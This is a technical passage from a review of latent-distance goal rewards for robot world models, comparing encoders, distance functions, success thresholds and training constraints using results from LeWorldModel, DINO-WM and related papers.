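where σ sets the scale. A few ordinary terms for smooth, safe motion go on top. The encoder trains on the same mismatch, under the constraint that ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ never exceeds ‖s′ − s‖. The robot can therefore cover a large latent distance only by changing its real state a lot.

To send the trained robot to a goal state s_g, the program sets z = φ(s_g) − φ(s) and updates it at every step. This worked for target positions, in simulation and on the real robot, with no further training. But the encoder had mapped only the body's position and linear velocity, so two goals at the same position with different headings produce the same z. When Atanassov and colleagues added a third latent dimension, the robot could both reach a target position and face a requested direction.

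Their explanation is that position and velocity allow the largest movements through the latent space, so the encoder represents them first when that space is limited. A robot can walk many metres but can bend a joint only so far. The constraint also adds metres to radians, so the choice of units could influence what the encoder keeps. If the designer measured position in kilometres, walking would add almost nothing to the sum, and the encoder might keep the joint angles instead.

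The team also tried the skill-learning part of ASE, an earlier method that doesn't limit latent distance. With the same two-dimensional latent and the full measurements as input, the robot varied its joint positions instead of traveling. It began to walk when the team enlarged the latent or restricted the encoder's input to horizontal position.

Adding latent dimensions doesn't always add goals. Atanassov and colleagues used at most three dimensions and report that larger skill spaces make their encoder harder to train. They suggest that some measurements, such as pitch and roll, can't change much before the robot falls over. The goal may omit a feature that barely varies in the training data, even when the latent has enough dimensions to include it.

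### LeJEPA with too few or too many dimensions

The LeJEPA theorem assumes that the latent has exactly as many dimensions as the world has hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues also tested cases where the two numbers differ. They mixed eight hidden Gaussian variables nonlinearly into observations and trained encoders with latents of different sizes, using five seeds for each size. They measured how much of the hidden variables' variation a linear formula could recover from the latent.

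| Latent size | Variation recovered (R²) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.242 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.491 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 0.740 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 0.987 | 7.99 |
| 16 | 0.989 | 7.99 |
| 32 | 0.949 | 7.19 |
| 64 | 0.977 | 7.71 |

The participation ratio roughly counts the directions in which the latents vary. It is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the latents' covariance matrix. The ratio equals the latent size up to 8 and falls below it at larger sizes, so a designer can use it to estimate the number of hidden variables without knowing what they are.

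An encoder with only four dimensions for eight variables recovers four of them well and the others poorly. Klindt and colleagues don't say which four it keeps. A variable whose values in two views have correlation ρᵢ adds 2(1 − ρᵢ) to the alignment loss if the encoder keeps it. Every ρᵢ is the same in this test, so all 70 ways to choose four of the eight variables have the same lowest loss.

If each seed chose its four variables at random, two encoders would share two of them on average. For a goal at the mean, their squared distances to the goal would then have an average correlation of 0.5, so the run-specific share of a squared-distance reward would also be 0.5. For a latent of M numbers and N hidden variables, the expected correlation is M/N. Real training may be less arbitrary, because the mixing could make some variables easier to extract, and every seed might then keep the same ones.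 The recovery scores at this size vary by at most 0.01 between seeds, which shows that each encoder kept about the same amount of information, but not whether they kept the same variables.

Outside such a test, some variables change faster than others, and the loss is lowest if the encoder keeps the slowest ones, which have the largest ρᵢ. Retrained encoders should agree about these variables more often, but users may care about others. Lighting that stays constant throughout each recording has a ρᵢ near 1, so an encoder with a small latent would prioritize the lighting over a cube that the robot keeps moving. LeWorldModel's loss is somewhat different because its predictor receives the action, so encoding a cube's movement adds less to the loss when that movement follows predictably from the robot's actions.

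Making the latent larger than necessary can cause other problems. Up to 16 dimensions, the spare ones collapse and the encoder loses nothing. At 32 and 64, the encoder loses one of the eight variables with some seeds. Runs at each size use the same data and loss, so the seed determines whether a goal can include a given variable. As in the arm-and-cube example, a high correlation could hide the difference. If one encoder recorded all eight variables equally well and another did the same for only seven, their squared distances to a goal at the mean would have a correlation of √(7/8), or about 0.94.

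Spare dimensions can also change the goal ranking without any loss of information. In another test, the spiral mixed two hidden variables, and the encoders filled their spare dimensions with nonlinear functions of them. With an eight-dimensional latent, a linear formula still recovered the variables from the latent with an R² of 0.976, but a linear formula predicting the latent from the variables reached only 0.613. Much of the remaining variation comes from nonlinear terms, which also contribute to Euclidean distance.

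### LeWorldModel's size, regularization and architecture

Something similar may have happened in TwoRoom, where only the agent's position varies but the latent has 192 numbers. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel planned worse there than PLDM, although a linear formula recovered the agent's position equally well from both (correlation 0.996). They suggest that the encoder has trouble matching a high-dimensional Gaussian when the data are so simple. They also name the predictor and the planning procedure as possible causes, so the result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

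Among encoders trained on Push-T with latents of various sizes, planning success dropped when the latent had fewer than about 184 dimensions and levelled off above that. Five numbers are enough to describe the positions of the pusher and the block and the block's angle, so lack of room can't by itself explain such a high threshold. Smaller latents may be harder to train or to predict. These results show which latent sizes work for planning, but not which features, if any, the smaller encoders drop.

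Changing the weight λ of SIGReg made less difference. The success rate stayed above 80% for λ between 0.01 and 0.2, peaked near 0.09, and fell sharply only at 0.5, where the regularizer outweighs the prediction loss.

Maes and colleagues changed other parts of the recipe too. All of these results are for Push-T.

| Change to the default recipe | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None (vision transformer encoder) | 96.0 ± 2.83 |
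| ResNet-18 encoder, a convolutional network | 94.0 ± 3.27 |
| Added loss for reconstructing the image | 86.0 ± 7.54 |
| Smaller predictor | 80.67 ± 6.54 |
| Larger predictor | 86.7 ± 3.06 |
| No dropout in the predictor | 78 ± 6.54 |
| Dropout of 0.5 in the predictor | 66.67 ± 4.11 |

The success rates of the two encoder architectures differ by one trajectory in 50. Maes and colleagues conclude that the method depends little on the choice of encoder, though these rates don't measure whether the two architectures rank near misses the same way.

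Changes to the predictor reduce performance more. They can also affect the encoder, because the two networks train together, so a recipe that performs worse may have a poorer predictor, different distances between real images, or both.

Probes, small models trained to predict a physical quantity from the latent, give more direct evidence about what a goal can include. On the cube task, Maes and colleagues probed three systems with a nonlinear network and reported the correlation between predicted and true values.

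| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Position of the arm's tip | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Heading of the arm's tip | 0.213 | 0.117 | 0.917 |
| Cube heading | 0.164 | 0.106 | 0.304 |

All three latents encode the positions almost completely, but only DINO-WM's contains much information about the orientation of the arm's tip. A user who photographs the arm with its tip rotated 90 degrees might expect the robot to copy the rotation, but LeWorldModel's latent hardly records it and so gives a planner little information for matching it. The success rate would not reveal this, because the task only requires moving the cube to a location.

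A poor score from a nonlinear probe is evidence that the latent is missing the feature, although a good score doesn't show how much the feature contributes to Euclidean distance. DINO-WM's encoder was pretrained on about 124 million varied images, and DINO-WM represents each frame with roughly 200 times as many vectors as LeWorldModel, so either the pretraining or the larger representation could explain the difference between the two models.

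### Pretrained encoders on the same tasks

A frozen pretrained encoder fixes the distances between images before the designer collects any robot data, so choosing the encoder is a large part of choosing the reward.

Rocamonde and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to reward a simulated humanoid for following a written instruction. They compared the rewards from four CLIP models with human labels using the EPIC distance, which depends on the correlation between two rewards. Larger models gave better rewards, and the humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest model's reward. Because the goal is a sentence, the comparison also includes changes in the text encoder.

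Hu and colleagues compared 14 pretrained vision models in *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods are Created Equal*. They used each model for reinforcement learning, for direct imitation and as a visual reward. A model's value depended heavily on how they used it. A model's reputation as a good input for robot policies is therefore weak evidence that its distances make a good reward.

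*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) compared five frozen encoders for planning on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. All five are large vision transformers, and their predictors share the same architecture. At points along an expert's demonstration, the team took the expert's next five control steps and 100 random alternatives. The predictor estimated the outcome of each sequence, and the score was the smallest cosine distance between any predicted latent and the latent of a later frame of the demonstration.

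The expert's percentile is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's. Guessing would give a percentile of 50. Alrasheed and colleagues define the plannable range as the distance, in control steps, to the farthest tested target for which the average percentile is at most 10. They repeated the calculation with a stricter and a looser limit.

| Encoder | What it learned to do in pretraining | Range, limit 5 | Range, limit 10 | Range, limit 20 |
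|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | match its own outputs for different views of an image | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | predict latents of video | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| V-JEPA 2 | predict latents of video | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| VideoMAEv2 | reconstruct pixels of video | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| VideoPrism | match video with text | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At the main percentile limit of 10, the range is either five or ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the tasks take 16 to 53 steps. The only targets tested were 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead, so a small difference in percentile can double the reported range. The encoders differ more clearly with the target 20 steps ahead, where the expert's average percentile was 21.1 for DINOv2 and 52.2 for VideoMAEv2. The VideoMAEv2 result is no better than guessing.

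These differences shrink when the predictor predicts all the way to the target. All five encoders then rank the expert's actions above random ones almost perfectly. To separate the encoders, the team replaced the random actions with slightly altered versions of the expert's, and DINOv2 fell to fourth. In full planning runs with three of the encoders, DINOv2 did best when the target was a distant subgoal or a final goal image, and V-JEPA 2.1 did best with subgoals five steps ahead. V-JEPA 2.1 was among the top two in all three kinds of comparison. The best encoder therefore depends on how far away the goal is and how closely the alternative actions resemble the expert's, even when the tasks stay the same.

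The encoder isn't always the cause of a short range. In a control experiment, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the predictor with the real simulator and the latent distance with the true distances of the hand and objects from the target. Success with a five-step plan still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps ahead to 20. Reaching a distant goal can require a detour, such as moving the gripper around an object before grasping it, and a short plan that minimises distance will avoid the detour under any encoder.

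The team attributes the remaining differences to each encoder as a whole. The five encoders differ in training data and feature format as well as in objective, so the comparison can't show, for example, that predicting latents makes a better reward than reconstructing pixels.

### A better encoder or another goal

If one encoder leads to more success than another, it may measure the intended goal more accurately. The less successful encoder could be noisy, or it could consistently measure something else. In the puck example, an encoder that records only the hand would give a poor reward for moving the puck but a precise one for a different task.

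| Design | Can it show that an encoder serves the intended goal better? | Can it show that two encoders define different goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Task success with each encoder | yes, together with the rest of the system | no |
| Ranking expert actions above others | yes, if the expert pursues the intended goal | no |
| Agreement with human labels | yes | only if the two scores differ |
| Probing for physical quantities | no | in part: it finds features that a goal can't include |
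| Comparing two encoders' distances on the same states | no | yes |

Most of the experiments above belong to the first two rows, where the simulator or the expert supplies the goal and the experimenter tests how well each encoder serves it. Five encoders with the same plannable range could still score near misses differently, and an encoder with a shorter range could rank states much as the others do, but less precisely.

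Comparing rewards with human labels gives slightly more information, because EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality. If two encoders' rewards are at distances of 0.3 and 0.4 from the labels, they must be between 0.1 and 0.7 from each other. The rewards must therefore differ if their distances from the labels differ, but they could be identical or far apart if those distances are equal.

A goal image can differ from the intended goal. Alrasheed and colleagues gave the V-JEPA 2.1 planner an image of the completed task, taken either from the same episode or from another one in which the objects could start in different places. Extending the plan from five steps to 30 raised success from 30% to 52% with the image from the same episode, but only from 25% to 32% with the image from another episode, and success fell on five of the 16 tasks. One possible reason is that latent distance also depends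 on the objects' positions in the goal image, which the task doesn't require the robot to reproduce.

In a simulator, a designer can measure the relative weight an encoder gives to puck error and hand error. The designer moves the puck 1 cm from its goal position, records the latent distance to the goal, then puts the puck back and moves the hand until the latent distance is the same. If the hand has to move 2 cm, the encoder treats 1 cm of puck error as equal to 2 cm of hand error. Repeating this for many goals would distinguish noise, which makes the ratio vary erratically from scene to scene, from a different objective, which keeps the ratio steady for each encoder but different between encoders. To call one encoder better, the designer would also need to specify the right ratio, which a goal photograph doesn't show.

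## Normalization, choice of distance and success thresholds

The reward depends on the distance function as well as the encoder, so designers can change how much puck error counts relative to hand error without retraining the encoder. Most goal rewards use Euclidean distance, but cosine, Mahalanobis and whitened distances can rank the same states differently. A sparse reward also depends on the success threshold ε.

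### Four distances on one encoder

Cosine distance is 1 − u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), so it depends on the angle between two latents and not on their lengths. For latents of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − u·v), so dividing every latent by its length and then using Euclidean distance gives the same ranking as cosine distance. Alrasheed and colleagues scored their plans this way.

The whitened distance between latents u and v is √((u − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − v)), where Σ is the covariance of the latents over a set of images. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this divides each one by its standard deviation. Mahalanobis distance has the same form but can use another matrix in place of Σ. Nair and colleagues tried the encoder's precision, which divides each coordinate by the standard deviation σ that the encoder outputs for the current image.

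In the following example, the goal has latent (0, 4), state a has (2, 4) and state b has (0, 7). As before, a is off by 2 on the puck axis and b by 3 on the hand axis.

| Distance | a | b | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2 | 3 | a |
| Cosine | 0.11 | 0 | b |
| Whitened, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 | 4 | 2 | b |
| Mahalanobis, with σ = 0.5 at a and σ = 2 at b | 4 | 1.5 | b |

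Cosine distance gives b the maximum reward because b lies on the line from the origin through the goal. Adding (4, −4) to every latent doesn't change the Euclidean distances, but it puts a, instead of b, on the line from the origin through the shifted goal. The cosine distance is then 0 for a and 0.2 for b. Two encoders that differ only by a shift can therefore produce different rewards under cosine distance. Subtracting the mean latent before computing the distance prevents this.

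The effect of ignoring vector length persists in high-dimensional latent spaces. If the latent has many independent standard Gaussian coordinates, differences in the lengths of the states' latent vectors account for a third of the variance in squared Euclidean distance to a typical goal. The correlation between squared Euclidean and cosine distance is then √(2/3), or about 0.82, which corresponds to an EPIC distance of 0.30 between the two rewards. Changing the distance formula can therefore alter a reward this much even with the same encoder.

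Nair and colleagues found that Euclidean distance worked better than Mahalanobis distance, despite the latter's link to the probability of the goal latent z_g. If the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ(s) and a standard deviation σᵢ(s) for each latent dimension, the log-probability of z_g is

−½ Σᵢ (z_{g,i} − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ(s)² − Σᵢ log σᵢ(s) + constant.

The first sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The reward omits the second sum, which penalises large values of σ. Without that penalty, an agent can get a higher reward by moving to a scene for which the encoder is uncertain, such as state b in the table.

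Whitening has an advantage for contrastive encoders, whose training loss can leave any invertible linear map undetermined. If a second encoder's latents are Az, their covariance is AΣAᵀ, and

(Au − Av)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Au − Av) = (u − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − v).

If the designer estimates both covariances from the same images, the map A cancels and both encoders give the same whitened distances. The choice of images determines how much weight each variable gets. If the cube's position has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the data, whitening multiplies cube errors by 5. If the robot moves the cube more and the standard deviation is 0.5, whitening multiplies them by 2.

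Whitening can also increase disagreement between encoders. In the arm-and-cube example, it enlarges the cube's coordinate in one encoder and the lighting's coordinate in the other. The correlation between the two encoders' squared distances to a goal at the mean falls from 0.998 to 0.5.

Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation isn't a safe substitute for whitening, because it can make distances differ between encoders whose Euclidean distances are identical. Suppose two encoders both record the arm and the cube, but the second rotates the latent space by 45 degrees, which leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. The first encoder's coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, while both of the second's have a standard deviation of 0.72, because each mixes the arm and the cube. If one state has the arm off by 0.5 and another has the cube off by 0.2, their rescaled distances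 are 0.5 and 1.0 under the first encoder but 0.69 and 0.28 under the second.

### Information that latent distance barely uses

A latent can contain a feature that hardly affects the distance. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) defines the metric leverage of a direction as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random latents, which is 2λ for a direction with variance λ. In the arm-and-cube example, the arm has a leverage of 2 and the cube 0.08, so the cube contributes about 4% of the average squared distance. A linear formula could still recover the cube's position exactly by multiplying a small coordinate by a large number.

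Hu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between latent distance and distance in the simulator's task variables.

| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Small models trained on the latents could recover most of the task variables from either system, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. The team chose the variables and put them on comparable scales, so a low correlation means disagreement with their particular weighting of errors.

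Low leverage may be part of the cause. SIGReg pushes LeWorldModel's 192 directions towards equal variance but doesn't fully achieve it, as shown by effective ranks of only 18.6 and 67.8 in the TwoRoom reproduction. Directions unrelated to the task could also lower the correlation. Even if all 192 directions had equal variance, five held the task variables and the other 187 varied independently, the correlation between squared distance over all 192 directions and squared distance over those five would be only √(5/192), or 0.16.

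Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, argue that the regularizer itself makes unrelated directions contribute to the distance, because it encourages variance even in directions that have nothing to represent. They call this variance noise, meaning variation that the current latent doesn't predict. They drop the noisy directions from the distance and leave the encoder, predictor and search unchanged.

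To find those directions, they fit a matrix A that predicts the next latent as Az. They assume that the latents follow a standard Gaussian at every step, so noise must replace any variance that A doesn't carry forward. The noise covariance is therefore I − AAᵀ. A direction that A multiplies by 0.99 has a noise variance of 0.02, and one that it multiplies by 0.3 has a noise variance of 0.91. The new planning cost uses only the k directions with the least noise:

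C_k = ‖U_kᵀẑ_H − U_kᵀz_g‖,

where the columns of U_k are those directions. Jang and Ryoo also require AAᵀ = AᵀA, which makes the same directions the least noisy over any number of steps. They choose k on validation episodes and test on 50 others.

With a planning horizon of ten steps, keeping k chosen directions raised success from 60.0% to 96.7% on TwoRoom and from 42.0% to 96.7% on PointMaze-UMaze, a small maze. Success on a larger maze rose by 15.3 points. Keeping k random directions gave no comparable gain. But on Reacher and the cube task, the chosen directions did no better than random ones, and Push-T needed all 192 directions.

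Jang and Ryoo then trained TwoRoom models with other regularizers. Success under the projected cost rose from 40.0% to 98.7% with another Gaussian regularizer, and from 58.0% to 94.7% with one that produces sparse, non-negative latents. It stayed at 52.0% for a model without a regularizer. The results fit the claim that regularizers fill spare directions with noise, but the gain with sparse latents suggests the noise needn't be Gaussian.

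Predictable directions aren't always the ones a user cares about. Because the fit ignores the robot's actions, the projected distance could keep steady lighting and drop a cube that the robot often moves, as could an encoder with too small a latent. This may be one reason the method helps in mazes but not with objects, although Jang and Ryoo instead suggest that contact between objects may break their assumptions.

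*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) compares latent distance with real distance for 7,140 pairs of positions, using the later TwoRoom checkpoint from *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*.

| Real distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance hardly changes once the agent is more than about 80 units from the goal, and it falls slightly at the longest range, so moving away from a distant goal can lower the planner's cost. In an earlier test with distant goals, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began in 26 of 37 failed episodes. Yet a linear formula recovered the agent's position from the same latents with an R² of 0.992.

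Singh replaced latent distance with the distance between decoded positions and changed nothing else. For goals 100 frames ahead, success rose from 26% to 88%. Thirty-one of the 50 episodes changed from failure to success, and none changed from success to failure. On LeWorldModel's released weights, success rose from 14% to 70%. A cost function learned from the number of frames between images did better on the first checkpoint (98%) but worse on the released weights (34%).

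These gains are far larger than the spread between training seeds on Push-T. But decoding position works so well partly because only position varies in TwoRoom. For a scene with a puck, a hand and a lamp, the designer would have to choose which quantities to decode and how to weight them, whereas with latent distance both are determined by training.

Singh also found that latent distance tracks real distance much better in some trained models than in others. Across four TwoRoom checkpoints, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.42 to 0.87, and long-range success rose with it, from 14% to 80%. The wall's effect also differed. At equal physical distance, positions in different rooms were 1.79 times as far apart in the reproduction's early checkpoint as positions in the same room, while in the later checkpoint squared latent distance was 4% smaller between rooms than within one.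 The training recipes differed and each model had only one seed, so the recipe, the seed or both could explain the differences.

### Choosing a success threshold

How strict a distance threshold is depends on the number of latent dimensions. For two independent latents with d standard Gaussian coordinates, each coordinate of the difference has variance 2, so the typical distance is about √(2d).

| Latent size d | Typical distance | Random pairs within ε = 5 | ε that accepts 1% of pairs |
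|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.7 | 29% | 3.4 |
| 192 | 19.6 | almost none | 17.3 |

In the larger space, distances cluster tightly around 19.6, so the acceptance rate is very sensitive to scale. If a retrained encoder shrank every distance by 9%, a threshold of 17.3 would accept 29% of random pairs instead of 1%, even though no goal ranking had changed.

Within a single encoder, the same threshold can also be easier to meet for some goals than for others. With d = 16 and ε = 5, about 59% of random states meet it when the goal's latent is closer to the mean than 95% of latents, compared with about 5% when the goal's latent is farther from the mean than 95% of latents.

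The designer can correct for both effects by setting ε to a quantile of the distances from the goal to a reference set of images. For each encoder and goal, the designer chooses the ε that accepts a fixed share of the set, such as 1%. However, the share is arbitrary. If 5% of the reference images show the goal, a 1% quantile rejects at least four-fifths of those images.

Labelled successes are a more meaningful standard for choosing the threshold ε. A person or a simulator marks which images satisfy the goal, and the designer picks ε by weighing precision (the share of accepted images that are real successes) against recall (the share of real successes that are accepted).

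Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, calibrate a threshold from demonstrations of robot arms handling cables. They encode the demonstrations, measure the distance ‖z_t − z_{t+m}‖ between states m steps apart, and set

ε = μ + kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those distances and k is a number that the designer picks. If an encoder doubles every distance, ε doubles too. The designer still has to choose m, for which the team used 10 on two tasks and 5 on the two hardest. At the robot's ten steps per second, states up to about a second apart in a demonstration therefore tend to count as the same goal.

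In a test on one task, a gap of one step made ε too small, because demonstrations slow down at delicate stages, where consecutive states are nearly identical. This lowered recall and slowed learning. Large gaps led to rewards for too many wrong states. Davchev and colleagues also point out that a robot can be within ε of a target position and still fail to insert a plug. They use the latent threshold only for practice goals drawn from recorded states, and reward the completed task with a separate signal from the environment.

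Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, give a reason to prefer a tight threshold. They trained a simulated arm to reach points while randomly flipping some of its rewards. The arm still learned when they turned many successes into failures, but its performance dropped sharply as they turned more failures into successes. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because failures are much more common. If 1% of states are real successes, mislabelling 10% of failures creates about ten false rewards for every true one. Unlike these flips, an encoder's errors aren't random. It may reward the same wrong state every time, which makes that state easier to exploit.

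Lin and colleagues set the threshold to zero, so the robot receives a reward only when the observation matches the goal exactly. The reward therefore no longer depends on latent distance. Because exact matches almost never happen by chance, the program often replaces the goal in a stored step with the observation that the robot reached.

Even after calibration, the accepted states may not be the intended ones. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) lists as a limitation that it does not address how to measure when a goal has truly been achieved. Its agents receive a reward when they come within a threshold distance of the goal in latent space, while the evaluation uses a threshold on the true position, 0.15 in 6-by-6 mazes. The program also updates the autoencoder about 430 times in a run of 4 million steps, so the same latent threshold can accept different positions during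 training.

### Equal acceptance rates, different states

Even when two encoders accept the same share of states, they may accept different ones. Neighbour overlap, described earlier, measures this difference when k is set to the number of states each encoder accepts.

The next table compares pairs of encoders. In each pair, the goal is at the mean and the coordinates are independent and Gaussian. The coordinates have equal variances before any stretch, except in the arm-and-cube pair.

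| Difference between the encoders | Overlap when each accepts 10% | Overlap when each accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All distances doubled | 100% | 100% |
| One of two axes doubled | 80% | 78% |
| One records the cube, the other the lighting | 63% | 21% |
| Unrelated latents | 10% | 1% |

Quantile calibration fully corrects the change of scale, because uniform scaling preserves every ranking, but it can't correct a change of shape. For the arm-and-cube pair, the overlap is also much lower at the tighter threshold. A loose threshold mostly tests whether the arm is near its target, which both encoders record, while a tight one also tests the cube or the lighting. The overlap should be measured at the ε that the agent will use.

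Calibrating the threshold on labelled successes can't make up for a missing feature either. Suppose a success requires both the arm and the cube to be within 0.1 of their targets. With the encoder that records lighting instead of the cube, the designer can raise ε until 95% of the labelled successes are accepted. But the cube's position has no effect on which states are accepted, and the cube is within 0.1 of its target in only 38% of them, so precision can't exceed 38% at any threshold. Successes alone can't reveal these false positives, so the labelled set needs near misses too.

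### States that no distance can separate

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, prove that if a renderer draws only positions, without motion blur, an encoder of single frames gives the same latent to an object at rest and to one passing through the same position. A cost based on one static goal image therefore can't favour stopping at the goal over coasting through it. This holds for every distance and threshold in this section, because the latent is the same in both cases.

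Zhang and colleagues tested LeWorldModel's released weights on Push-T, Reacher, the cube task and TwoRoom. Linear formulas recovered position with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98 but did no better than chance at recovering velocity. Retraining with another seed wouldn't help, because a single frame doesn't show velocity. Even if all the retrained encoders matched perfectly on the goal, a pendulum swinging past it could still register as a success.

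Their remedy adds a second code for motion, which a network computes from the differences between the latents of consecutive frames. When a frame repeats, the motion code is exactly zero, so "at rest" has a definite representation. On tasks that require stopping at the goal, this reduced the final distance by 55% for a pendulum and 64% for a pole balanced on a cart, compared with a model that used single frames.

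A lower mean final distance doesn't always mean more successes. In an invented example, one controller ends nine episodes at distance 0.1 from the goal and a tenth at distance 6, while another ends all ten at distance 0.3. The second controller has the lower mean (0.3 versus 0.69), but with a success threshold of 0.2, the first succeeds nine times and the second never does.

| Controller | Mean final distance | Success at ε = 0.2 | Success at ε = 0.4 |
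|---|---|---|---|
| Usually precise, one large failure | 0.69 | 90% | 90% |
| Always slightly off | 0.30 | 0% | 100% |

The second controller has a 57% lower mean but never succeeds at the tighter threshold. Raising ε to 0.4 reverses the order of the two success rates without changing either controller's behaviour. Publishing each episode's final distance in physical units would let readers apply their own threshold.

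## Methods that make retrained encoders agree

When a training objective does not fully determine latent distances, designers can add a constraint that reduces the range of possible distances. Gaussian regularization is one such constraint, and replacing Euclidean distance with geodesic distance has a similar purpose. Other constraints come from recorded behaviour, simulator variables, reference images or additional encoders.

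A constraint can raise task success without making encoders agree. Suppose five retrained planners succeed 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70% of the time, and adding the constraint raises each rate by 20 points. The average improves, but the spread stays the same. A direct test would be to train ten encoders with the constraint and ten without it, then compare the two groups' mean pairwise correlation of goal rewards. The papers below mostly report success rates instead.

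Some papers report how well latent distance matches a target, such as the number of steps between two states. This is indirect evidence that retrained encoders agree. If two encoders' distances each have correlation r with the same target, their correlation with each other is at least 2r² − 1. If their deviations from the target are uncorrelated, their correlation with each other is r². For r = 0.9, these values are 0.62 and 0.81. A low r doesn't imply disagreement, because encoders can all deviate from the target in the same way. A higher r raises the minimum correlation between encoders but doesn't prove that their agreement has increased.

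### Matching distance to the number of steps

Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, train a planning cost to count the steps between recorded frames. They keep LeWorldModel's encoder, predictor and SIGReg, and add a small network that computes

d(z, z_g) = ‖p(z) − p(z_g)‖ + max_k max(0, q_k(z) − q_k(z_g)),

where p and q are learned functions of the latent. Because of the second term, going from A to B can cost more than going back. For frames i and j of one recording, training pushes d towards j − i. A second loss keeps the cost between frames of different recordings above a margin, and a third improves predictions over the planner's five-step horizon. These losses also change the encoder, so the team could still plan with Euclidean distance where that worked better.

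| Task | Cost used after step training | LeWorldModel success (%) | Success after step training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | step cost | 97.4 ± 1.3 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Reacher | step cost | 96.0 ± 1.9 | 97.0 ± 2.4 |
| Push-T | Euclidean | 83.6 ± 3.2 | 86.0 ± 4.2 |
| Cube | Euclidean | 68.0 ± 2.8 | 82.2 ± 2.9 |

The comparison uses ten evaluation seeds with the checkpoint and the episodes fixed, so it gives no evidence about a second training run.

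Bai and Xiong also removed components one at a time on Push-T, using three seeds. With Euclidean planning, the full method succeeded 85.3% of the time. Success fell to 77.3% without the loss on different recordings, 60.0% without the five-step loss, and 57.3% when a symmetric distance replaced d. The standard deviations were all between 3.5 and 4.2 points, so there is no sign that the components reduce the spread in success.

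One test on Push-T used three independently trained checkpoints. The step cost had a rank correlation of 0.914 ± 0.018 with the number of steps, compared with 0.785 ± 0.016 for Euclidean distance in the same checkpoints. By the formula above, the rank correlation between two checkpoints with the average score must be at least 0.67 for the step cost, but only at least 0.23 for Euclidean distance. This is the best evidence that step training could make goal rankings more repeatable, although the checkpoints' agreement with each other has not been measured.

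Planning with the more accurate step count succeeded 69.0% of the time on Push-T, compared with 86.0% for Euclidean distance on the same checkpoint. Most of the additional failures came after the pusher had touched the block, when success depends on small corrections to the block's position and angle.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, build the constraint into the encoder's own distance. They define V(s, g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ and train it to equal the value of a task that charges 1 for every step before the goal. For each recorded step from s to s′, the error is

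x = −1 + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g).

The loss weights positive errors more than negative ones, which pushes V towards the best route in the data instead of the average one. A state k steps from the goal should end up at distance (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which grows more slowly as k increases. With γ = 0.98, moving from 10 to 20 steps away adds 7.5 to the distance, but moving from 100 to 110 adds only 1.2. Small training errors could therefore still reorder distant states from one run to the next.

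The value loss raised a standard JEPA's success rate from 55 to 63% on a wall task with small movements and from 89 to 94% with larger ones, but lowered it from 54 to 49% in a maze. A version with a directed distance did better on all three, at 71, 96 and 63%. Destrade and colleagues tested each method on 200 wall problems and 80 mazes to reduce evaluation noise, but they don't report how much the results vary across training seeds.

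Both methods define nearness by how much effort it takes to reach the goal, which may differ from what the designer meant. In the puck-and-hand example, suppose the hand moves one unit per step. From state b, it only has to return to rest, which takes three steps. From state a, it must reach the puck, push it two units and come back, which might take six. Every encoder that learned the step counts perfectly would then rank b as nearer to the goal, even if the designer cared mainly about the hand.

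The order also depends on who collected the data. If the recorded hand wandered for ten steps before returning from *b*, simple step counts would rank *a* as nearer. Destrade and colleagues warn that inefficient trajectories can make neighbouring states appear far apart, and that expert recordings avoid this but cover fewer states.

### Supervising distances with the true state

In a simulator, the designer can specify the distances more directly. Hu, Dubost and colleagues add a loss called SCALE to LeWorldModel's objective:

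L = 1 − corr(‖z_i − z_j‖², ‖q_i − q_j‖²).

Here q lists the simulator variables that the designer considers relevant, each divided by its standard deviation in the data. Each training step computes the correlation over 4,096 pairs of frames. The finished planner needs only images. If the correlation were perfect, every retrained encoder would give the same goal ranking.

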